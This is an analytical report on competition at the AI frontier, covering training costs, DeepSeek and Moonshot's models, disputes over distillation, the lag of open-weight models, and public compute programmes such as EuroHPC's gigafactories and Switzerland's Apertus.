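xAI used the chips for much larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok-3, which followed six months later, took 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 15 times as much. At the cloud prices that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024, a run the size of Grok-3's would cost roughly $2.4 billion. That is consistent with Konwinski's claim that a new frontier model costs billions, although xAI paid less than the rental price because it owned its chips. At 30 per cent of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would take six months to complete such a run.

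Few other founders could copy xAI's path, because it spent billions before it had much revenue, and investors accepted that largely because Elon Musk was asking. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI in an all-share deal that valued it at about $250 billion. The takeover didn't remove a competitor, since the Grok models continue under the name SpaceXAI. But xAI lasted less than three years as an independent company, and its models now depend on the finances of a much larger one.

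The newer American laboratories have far less to spend. Reflection and Thinking Machines each raised $2 billion in a single round in 2025, whereas Anthropic planned to raise about $100 billion when it listed its shares, as Heute reported in November. Thinking Machines released a lower-cost model that month, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Such a model may be profitable, but it isn't an attempt to overtake the leaders.

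### Three companies that gave up the race

Three start-ups founded shortly before 2023 stopped developing frontier models within five months of one another in 2024, each through a deal with a large technology company.

- **Inflection AI**, founded in 2022, had raised $1.3 billion in one round in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its technology.
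- **Adept**, also founded in 2022, lost its chief executive and much of its team to Amazon in June, and Amazon licensed its technology.
- **Character.AI**, founded in 2021, lost its two founders to Google in August. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion for a licence and other terms, and the company turned to other developers' models for much of its work.

Inflection is the most informative of the three because it had trained at the frontier's scale. It reported using 10²⁵ FLOP to train Inflection-2 in 2023, which few companies had matched at the time. The EU's threshold of the same size didn't apply until August 2025, and President Biden's threshold was ten times higher. Adept said its original plan would have required spending much of its attention on raising money for its models. No compute rule pushed either company out, so both are evidence that the cost of scale was the obstacle.

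The deals also show that a developer's exit can strengthen a leading cloud company even when the developer stays in business. Microsoft, Amazon and Google got the staff and a technology licence without buying the companies. The British competition authority treated Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team as a merger and cleared it in September 2024.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In contrast to xAI, DeepSeek, founded in Hangzhou in July 2023, became known for low training costs. Its technical report on the V3 model, published in December 2024, gave a training cost of $5.576 million. Many commentators took this to mean that a company could now build a leading AI model for about that amount.

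The figure comes from multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to running 2,048 chips continuously for 57 days, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. According to the report, it covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also omits salaries and the cost of buying the chips, about $60 million for that cluster at roughly $30,000 each. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, at $294,000, with similar omissions. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

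The fair comparison for DeepSeek-V3's final training run is with American companies' final runs. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's" to train. V3 came six months later and was perhaps several times cheaper, a real saving but one in line with the steady improvement of algorithms. A newcomer hoping to repeat it would need hundreds of millions of dollars, not just the $6 million for the final run.

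DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American export controls of October 2022. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, but exchanges data with its neighbours less than half as fast. This matters because a large model doesn't fit on one chip, and chips waiting for one another's results do no work. DeepSeek reduced the traffic in several ways:

- It divided the model into specialised parts, so that only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters work on any one piece of text.
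- It stored many numbers in 8 bits rather than the usual 16, which halves the data for each.
- It reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication.

DeepSeek could have bought H800 chips legally until the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023. High-Flyer had also bought about 10,000 of the older A100 chips before any controls existed. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that skilled engineers can work around slower links between chips, but it is much weaker evidence of what they could do without the chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

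The next model to come close to the frontier, DeepSeek-V3.2, used even less compute relative to the model it nearly matched. It scored 146.5 on Epoch AI's index in December 2025, about a point below Grok 4, which was released less than five months earlier. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of its speculative figure for Grok 4. Even if that figure is several times too high, nearly matching Grok 4 took much less compute than training it. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 153.5 by then, and by October 2026 DeepSeek's best model was 26 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's new index.

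### Kimi K3 and the dispute over distillation

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot said it was the largest open-weight model in the world and performed almost as well as Anthropic's Fable (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights ten days later (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026).

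After the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because demand was much higher than expected, according to *China's Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Moonshot was probably short of chips, since a company with plenty would rarely turn away paying customers. Publishing the weights partly gets around this problem, because other companies can serve the model on their own chips, but then those companies earn the money.

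On popular tests, K3 came close to the best American models at a slightly lower price, but it fell far behind in mathematics and in an independent British test of hacking skills (The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). The Decoder suggests that these gaps could be a sign of distillation from a stronger model. Distillation is a plausible explanation for the hacking gap, since leading American models refuse many such requests and there is little output to copy. It explains the mathematics gap less well, because the same models answer mathematical questions freely. Moonshot may instead have trained hardest on the skills that popular tests reward, or lacked the compute to train the others as well.

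Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of extracting its models' abilities in violation of its rules, and OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress. After K3's release, the US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions (ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026)). China's Commerce Ministry replied that the threats had no factual or legal basis.

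American companies disagree about distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others, later joined by OpenAI, signed a letter that defended it as a normal technique and asked officials to pursue only outright misappropriation. Amodei, who wants a crackdown, argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it, according to Hindustan Times.

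If Amodei is right, distillation lets developers enter the market cheaply and undercut the leaders on price, but they depend on the leaders' existing models and can't easily overtake them. They still limit what the leaders can charge, which is a large part of what competition is for. A successful ban on distillation would therefore protect the leaders' prices more than their technical lead. The evidence that K3 in particular depended on distillation is thin, since it rests on accusations by competitors and uneven test results.

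In October, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked first on one of Artificial Analysis's nine tests, in which agents carry out tasks through a computer's command line. Moonshot was already selling access to the model but hadn't released its weights. A company has more to gain from keeping a model closed as it nears the frontier, so releasing open weights may be a strategy for catching up.

### How far behind open-weight models are

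In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on Epoch's index (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points, but the change is too small to show a trend.

The figure in months is how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score five months earlier, in November 2025. The figure in points is the gap between the open model and the best closed model at the time. For K2.6, that was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7.

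The lag behind the frontier has shortened since 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 16 months to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview (*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*). R1 did not fully match o1-preview, however. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the June 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's index and found a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

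These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag nearer eight. Epoch found a lag of about seven months on its own test of reading furniture assembly instructions, and the jump from 3 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's more private index is also consistent with this. Private tests may overstate the gap, however. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them as well as the developers do.

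Developers four to eight months behind the leaders are close enough to hold down prices but too far behind to threaten to overtake them. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this pressure on prices depends on American customers being able and willing to use them.

### How many developers train at this scale

Epoch AI lists 33 models, up to about the middle of 2025, that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP. They come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. Sorting the models by the date of their announcement gives a rough history of entry:

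| | Developers that had passed 10²⁵ FLOP | New in the period |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 3 | OpenAI, Google, Inflection |
| End of 2024 | 11 | Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Nvidia, Zhipu, ByteDance, Aramco |
| Mid-2025 | 12 | Huawei |

Of the developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, only xAI and Mistral were founded in 2023 or later. The list leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the entrants that most worried the leading developers, because Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 were each trained with about half that much compute. It does include the Saudi oil company Aramco, which is not generally considered a frontier challenger.

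Far fewer models had passed the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's list has two, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4, and its later table adds Grok 4. That table also adds Alibaba's Qwen3-Max above 10²⁵ FLOP, which would bring the number of developers above that level to 13. Kumar and Manning's forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* implies that the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP will at least triple by the end of 2028, but the number of companies may not.

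These counts are uncertain. When a developer published too little information, Epoch estimated compute from test scores. That method was off by an average factor of 2.2 when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Epoch also named 22 more models that might be above the threshold.

### What the record can test

No government outside China required approval before release during these years, and the first American state law on frontier developers took effect only in January 2026. The American entries and exits therefore mostly reflect the cost of scale. A company founded in 2023 could reach the frontier with tens of billions of dollars behind it, while companies with one or two billion tended to sell their teams or stay behind. This record can't establish how a licensing requirement would have affected xAI, but xAI was the only such company to reach the frontier, so a licence that stopped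 it would have left no new American developer there.

China's record is an imperfect test of chip controls because Chinese developers could still use chips bought before each ban, weakened chips made for their market, and American chips legally rented abroad. Some also used smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, which could be a small or large part of the supply. The few H200s that reached China legally in July 2026 came too late to train K3.

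Better enforcement of the chip controls should widen the gap if the Chinese successes relied on chips that got past them, but should leave it about where it is if they relied on efficient engineering and distillation. GLM-5.2 supports the second explanation, because Hindustan Times reports that Zhipu says it trained the model entirely on Huawei's chips. The model scored 51 in June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 60, which would have met the three-quarters test. However, outsiders haven't confirmed Zhipu's account, and a company under American sanctions has good reasons to advertise its independence from Nvidia.

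The grace period in the November 2026 remote-access rule ends in mid-February 2027, and models trained after that will be the first to show the effect of losing rented chips. If the lag of open-weight models then grows from four months to a year and the leading developers raise their prices, chip controls will have protected those developers from their main low-cost competitors. If the lag stays at four months, the controls will have had little effect on competition at the frontier.

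It will take years to judge whether the American laws keep new developers from the frontier. xAI drew level with the leaders 28 months after its founding, and Moonshot launched K3 40 months after its own. At that pace, a company founded in early 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect, would reach the frontier between mid-2029 and mid-2030. A lack of newcomers before then would be very weak evidence that the laws keep them out. A flat count of large developers would also be very weak evidence, since the number had almost stopped growing by mid-2025, before the EU's duties began.

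A company that shelves a competitive model and blames a legal duty would still be much stronger evidence of entrenchment, as would several training runs that stop just under a threshold. Such runs could easily mislead, though. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat below the American threshold, but OpenAI released it before California passed its law. Outside estimates can be off by a factor of two, so they can't show whether a company deliberately kept a run below a threshold or just happened to land near it. Only the developers' own records could, and regulators would have to request them from companies that the law exempts.

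Newcomers that cross the financial thresholds, take on the full duties and keep closing the gap with incumbents would be evidence against entrenchment. The record will most likely be mixed, with one or two very rich companies entering and many others selling their teams. The same thing happened without the laws, so this outcome would give little reason to blame them.

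## Whether public compute narrows the gap

Most challengers needed backing from investors or a cloud company before they could train anything. Public compute gives them another way to get computing power. A government pays for chips and gives time on them to people who couldn't otherwise afford it, rather than loosening a rule that favours large developers.

Governments provide public compute for four purposes: supporting academic research, testing models for safety, helping start-ups enter the market, and building a public model that can compete with those of the leading developers. These purposes require very different amounts of compute. A few hundred chips can supply several university laboratories, but xAI used around 100,000 to train one model in 2024.

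### What governments offer

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It has since supported more than 800 research projects with contributions from over 25 companies, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to turn parts of the pilot into lasting infrastructure.

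Congress still has not passed a law establishing NAIRR. The CREATE AI Act, which senators reintroduced in 2026, would make NAIRR permanent and give researchers, teachers and students computing time, access to AI models, curated data and places to test systems (FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*). Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years.

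NSF has also announced a $100 million programme for up to ten regional AI hubs. The programme will pay for coordination, staff training and course development, while states, universities, companies and philanthropists are expected to provide most of the computers. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a larger project, Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The department plans to build it with Nvidia and Oracle, mainly for its own scientific work.

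Europe has the most developed programme. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and 38 participating countries, buys supercomputers and splits the computing time with the countries that host them. It is setting up 19 "AI Factories" in 16 countries at a cost of €2.6 billion, each combining a supercomputer with staff who help users (EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026)). It also plans up to seven much larger "gigafactories", which private consortia would build and run.

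Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of two machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge has about 1,000 Intel chips. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

The IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, subsidises the rental of privately owned chips rather than building a national machine. Private cloud companies register chips with the mission, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the rent for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 the companies had registered more than 38,000 chips at an average price of less than a dollar an hour.

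CalCompute, California's planned public cloud, has no chips. SB 53, the same law that imposes duties on frontier developers, created a consortium to design it and report by January 2027. Building it would depend on funding from the legislature.

### The arithmetic against one private cluster

xAI's Memphis site makes a convenient yardstick. By the company's account, it had 200,000 chips in early 2025, and it has grown since. The table counts each of those as one Nvidia H100.

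With the chips now on the way, EuroHPC's machines would have the equivalent of about 40,000 Nvidia H100s. Axner (2026) counted 30,324 AI chips in its open machines in January, with another 27,104 on the way. About 4,500 of the chips in the open machines are H100s or similar. The other 25,800 are mostly older Nvidia A100s and AMD chips with about a third of an H100's rated speed, so they equal about 8,600 H100s. The 27,104 new chips roughly match the H100. More than half of the 40,000 is in JUPITER, a German machine that EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places fifth in the world on a standard scientific test.

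| Public programme | H100 equivalents | Compared with xAI's 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC machines, open or on the way in January 2026 | about 40,000 | 20% |
| India's registered chips | at most about 38,000 | 19% |
| Alps, Switzerland | about 10,700 | 5% |
| Britain's Isambard-AI and Dawn | about 6,300 | 3% |
| Nvidia's and Microsoft's pledges to the NAIRR pilot | about 1,300 | 0.6% |
| CalCompute | none | 0% |
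| Seven EU gigafactories, opening size (planned) | at least 220,000 | 110% |
| Seven EU gigafactories, full size (planned) | at least 600,000 | 300% |

The NAIRR row covers only part of that programme, which also uses government and university machines. Nvidia pledged $24 million of cloud computing and Microsoft $20 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the combined $44 million buys 22 million chip-hours, or about 1,300 chips running for two years. India's figure is probably too high because some of its registered chips are weaker than an H100.

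The comparison still overstates the public programmes' capacity. xAI could use its whole cluster for one model, while EuroHPC has divided its time among 2,334 projects. EuroHPC controls 35 to 50 per cent of each machine (EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*), and the host country or countries control the rest. Up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share can go to industrial innovation, according to slides published by the ADR Association (2025). Companies across the EU can therefore use at most 15 per cent of the 40,000 H100 equivalents, or 6,000, through EuroHPC at any one time. Host countries may give them more from their own shares.

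### How much of a gigafactory is public

The planned gigafactories would together open with more chips than xAI's cluster had in early 2025, but the public won't own them. The EU and its member states will buy a share of the computing time for five years.

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) asks for four medium-sized sites, each opening with at least 25,000 H100 equivalents, and three large ones, each opening with at least 40,000. The EU will pay €100 million for time at each medium site and €200 million at each large one, and the participating countries must at least match it. The total is €2 billion:

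4 × €200 million + 3 × €400 million = €2 billion

At €2 per chip-hour, €2 billion would buy a billion hours, enough to run about 23,000 chips continuously for five years. That is roughly one more JUPITER, or a tenth of the seven sites' opening capacity. A higher price would buy fewer hours, and the public is also paying for software and support, but the large discount expected in the tender would buy more.

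Private customers will use the other nine-tenths. The tender allows consortia to sign up hyperscalers as "anchor customers", which commit to large amounts of capacity and help pay for the site. The services those customers sell need not meet the EU's rules on data and control, although their users must pass security screening. In June, EuroHPC told bidding consortia that it would require average sales above €200 million a year and experience running an AI data centre. Start-ups can join a consortium, as Multiverse Computing has in Spain alongside Santander and Telefónica (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*), but could hardly lead one.

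The full-size figures depend on funding that is not yet in place. The EU has secured €1 billion of the €5 billion it has offered, and the rest awaits its next long-term budget. National contributions are uncertain as well. LeMagIT's *Infrastructure d'IA* reports that France has promised €100 million, and only for a project in France.

### Grants and the people who want them

IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) lists the three sizes of grant that EuroHPC offers companies. The last column gives their value at $2 per chip-hour.

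| Grant | Chip-hours | Longest duration | Decision | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 3 months | 2 working days | $10,000 |
| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | 3 months | 4 working days | $20,000 to $100,000 |
| Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million | 12 months | 2 weeks after the deadline | $100,000 to $4.8 million |

On chips of the same speed, the largest grant of 2.4 million chip-hours would have covered 86 per cent of the 2.788 million that DeepSeek used for the final training run of its V3 model. EuroHPC's older machines do about a third as much work in the same number of hours. Staff and earlier experiments would cost extra, as they did for DeepSeek.

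Access is free for small and medium-sized companies, while larger ones pay, according to LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. The EU counts a company as small or medium-sized only if it has fewer than 250 staff and modest sales or assets, so a successful start-up loses its free compute just as its needs grow. Exemptions in AI laws also end when a company grows.

Demand for free compute is strong, but demand for paid compute may be weaker. An EU-funded programme that helps small companies develop generative AI on supercomputers reached its limit of 250 proposals in less than 24 hours, according to CESGA, a Spanish supercomputing centre. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays interviews in which industry experts said very few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. Both reports can be true, because many small companies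 would use free chips but don't earn enough from customers to rent them.

Some companies have used public machines as a first step. When Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, EuroHPC's supercomputer in Italy, as well as CoreWeave. Mistral then moved on to private funding and rented chips. The Latvian company Tilde won 2 million chip-hours in an EU competition and trained a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages. India's government chose Sarvam AI to build a national model and gave it access to 4,096 H100s for six months. At 30 per cent of their rated speed, the chips could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, enough in principle to exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026.

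### Apertus

Switzerland has the best-documented example of a large model trained on a public supercomputer. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on up to 4,096 of the roughly 10,700 Nvidia GH200 chips in the centre's machine, Alps.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token, the fragments of words that a model reads. The larger version read about 15 trillion tokens:

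6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about three-fifths of the EU threshold. At 30 per cent of rated speed, the training run would take about 6 million chip-hours and cost $12 million at $2 an hour. The 4,096 chips would need two months if nothing went wrong.

The developers published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data, whereas open-weight developers such as Meta and DeepSeek do not publish all three. The model's training data excludes material from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, including pages collected before the owners objected. The model covers more than 1,000 languages.

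In the developers' own tests of general language ability, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus was about level with Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which was 14 months older, and slightly behind a comparable model from Alibaba. It was far behind the leading models. xAI had used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3, released seven months before Apertus, which was 73 times as much compute as Apertus used. At the usual fourfold growth in compute a year, that gap equals about three years of growth. OpenAI and others had also spent a year training their models to reason through hard problems, a step the first Apertus release did not include.

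Apertus trails the leading models partly because its team gave up useful data to respect website owners' wishes. But different data would not have made up for the shortage of compute. Running nothing else, Alps would have needed about four and a half years to complete a training run the size of Grok-3's, and JUPITER would need two. Apertus is therefore good evidence that a public institution can train a useful, fully open model for the price of a few kilometres of motorway, but that doing so doesn't make the institution a rival to OpenAI.

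### What scale each aim needs

Public compute has most clearly worked in academic research. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower, and only about a tenth had access to H100s. The sample was small, and dissatisfied researchers may have been more likely to respond, but the NSF also calls access across the United States "highly uneven". Grants of 5,000 to 50,000 chip-hours greatly help a researcher who has only eight old chips.

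In 2022, CSET asked more than 400 AI researchers what held back their work, and more of them cited a lack of talented people than a lack of compute. Academics didn't report being much more constrained by compute than researchers in industry. But the survey was done before ChatGPT, when a university could still train a model that people wanted to use. Still, more computing time helps a university only if it can keep people who know how to use it, and the leading companies pay those people much more.

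Safety testing needs less compute than many people assume, and access to the model is often the harder problem. An outside group can test a closed model only through whatever access its developer allows. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, but the largest are now too big for most laboratories to run. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes one byte, the weights alone fill the memory of 35 H100s. A Fast Lane grant of 50,000 GPU-hours would be enough to run one copy on 40 chips for 52 days, which is long enough for a serious study.

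Public programmes seem well suited to supporting safety research. In Britain, the government promised its AI Security Institute priority access to national supercomputers. Congress has not yet written the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into law, although the House Science Committee advanced a bill to do so in June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The CREATE AI Act's offer of access to models may matter more to safety researchers than its offer of chips.

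The evidence on **start-up entry** is mixed. Public grants can support a company through its first model, and such a company can later grow large, as Mistral did. But Mistral had raised €105 million before it released anything, so we can't tell whether it would have failed without Leonardo. The 6,000 H100 equivalents available to companies through EuroHPC are ample for adapting open models and training small ones, but they are too few to bring any company to the frontier when split among hundreds. Public compute therefore probably helps most in the part of the market that was already easiest to enter.

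**A public frontier developer** would need more compute than the EU's AI Factories provide. Council of the EU (2025) said that even the most advanced of them, with up to 25,000 chips, are "only capable of developing middle-range AI models". The public share of the planned gigafactories would provide more. If one run used all seven sites' public hours for a year, about 200 million chip-hours, it would reach 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little under half of Grok-3's compute. But EuroHPC would have to cancel everyone else's grants, and the sites won't open until 2028, more than three years after Grok-3.

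Other funding has also fallen short of the cost of a frontier training run. In August 2025, NSF and Nvidia together promised $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, to build fully open models for science. A training run the size of Grok-3's would cost about $850 million at $2 per chip-hour, down from roughly $2.4 billion at 2024 cloud prices.

Konwinski accepts that his proposed research commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. He expects scarcity to push it towards new model designs, evaluations and safety methods that the companies might overlook. That is a sensible aim, and DeepSeek's work on slower chips suggests that scarcity can lead to good engineering. But the commons wouldn't produce a commercial competitor to the largest laboratories unless somebody turned its research into a product.

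### Where the money goes

The AI Now Institute raised the best-known objection in 2021, when officials were planning NAIRR. It argued that a public programme meant to reduce dependence on the big cloud companies will increase it if the programme rents capacity from them. NAIRR has partly taken this approach by relying on donated cloud credits. Researchers who learn on Microsoft's cloud with free credits will probably stay there when the credits run out, because cloud companies are hard to leave.

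In Europe the public owns or co-owns the supercomputers but buys most of the chips abroad. The chips for the AI gigafactories will be American too (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*).

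The objection is stronger on dependence than on profit. Nvidia's data centre business sold $107.6 billion of products in the quarter to October 2026. Even if all of the gigafactories' first €2 billion went to Nvidia, it would equal about two days of those sales. Nvidia is also a different incumbent from OpenAI or Google, so a public laboratory that buys its chips may still weaken those companies. The tender tries to reduce dependence by requiring plans for European-controlled software within four years of opening and encouraging European chips in the second phase. The chip provision is mostly aspirational, because nobody in Europe yet sells a chip that competes with Nvidia's for training.

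While memory is short, public purchases of chips for gigafactories also leave fewer for other buyers. The seven sites' opening capacity would be about 1.5 per cent of the world total as of January 2026, so the effect on prices should be small, but some of the buyers who miss out could be neoclouds or start-ups.

### Delay, ageing machines and politics

The Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025 and expected to choose the winners by the end of that year. It opened the tender in July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November, then moved the deadline for large sites first to 3 December and then to 30 December. Bids for medium sites are now due on 4 February 2027, because some countries had not finished their budgets (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the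 delay "very regrettable" in Lisbon and said she hoped projects could start within a year (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)).

Winners will then have up to 18 months to open their sites, whereas xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in 122 days. If the winners sign contracts in spring 2027, the first sites could open as late as autumn 2028, three and a half years after the announcement. The largest training runs would grow about 130-fold in that time if they grew fourfold each year.

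Governments can move faster by renting compute instead of building it, as India does, but renting brings back the problem of dependence on cloud companies. Delays matter less for some aims than for others. EuroHPC answers a linguist's request for 5,000 chip-hours in two days, and the machine is already running. But a gigafactory promised for 2028 won't help a start-up trying to catch up with a leader four months ahead.

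Ageing hardware also limits frontier developers more than academics. Leonardo's A100s, which opened to users in 2023, are rated at about a third of the H100's speed and far below Nvidia's newest chips. Most academic work can still use them, but a frontier run would take too long. A public frontier developer would therefore have to replace its machines every two or three years, and few public budgets are large enough for that. The gigafactory tender requires that the cost per unit of performance not rise in the second phase, but the public would still be buying time on the first machines for five years.

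Politics affects who gets public compute. EuroHPC expects the seven gigafactories to be in at least seven countries (EuroHPC JU (2026)), and NSF will give no state or region more than one hub. In Britain, a new government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects in August 2024, then ten months later restored most of the funding for the largest, a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Spreading computers across many sites is reasonable for helping universities in many places but harmful for building one frontier model, because seven sites of 40,000 chips can't easily do the work of one site with 280,000.

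Defenders of public compute reply that private allocation is political too, since Nvidia chooses its customers and cloud companies favour developers they have invested in. Public programmes at least publish their criteria. EuroHPC approves small grants to companies in the order applications arrive and has experts review large ones, so applicants don't need to have a sales relationship or sell a stake.

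### Free tests for developers that owe them

Governments could also use public compute to help small developers comply with the rules. A government that requires developers to test their models could give small developers the compute to do so, reducing the burden of a fixed compliance cost. The EU already has most of what this would require. It must generally give small companies free access to its regulatory "sandboxes", where they can try out AI systems under official supervision. The top level of service that public bodies will buy from the gigafactories includes tools for checking compliance with the AI Act.

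The saving would be modest. Suppose a developer runs eight copies of its model for a month, each on eight chips. That takes about 46,000 chip-hours, worth $92,000 at $2 an hour, and fits inside one Fast Lane grant. If the developer's duties cost $2 million a year, free chips would cover less than 5 per cent. Most of the rest goes on staff and outside auditors. As with the fee waivers for small drug companies, the subsidy would pay for the cost that was easiest to afford. Free time with qualified evaluators would be worth much more, particularly if auditors are scarce when the first American deadlines arrive.

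Free testing compute would do little for competition under the American state laws, because small developers owe no expensive tests and those above $500 million in revenue can pay for their own. It might, however, persuade some exempt developers to test models that nobody else is checking. Subsidised testing makes most sense in Europe, where a young company with no income can owe the full duties. A company like Sarvam could use public chips to train a model that crosses the EU's threshold, then lack the money to comply.
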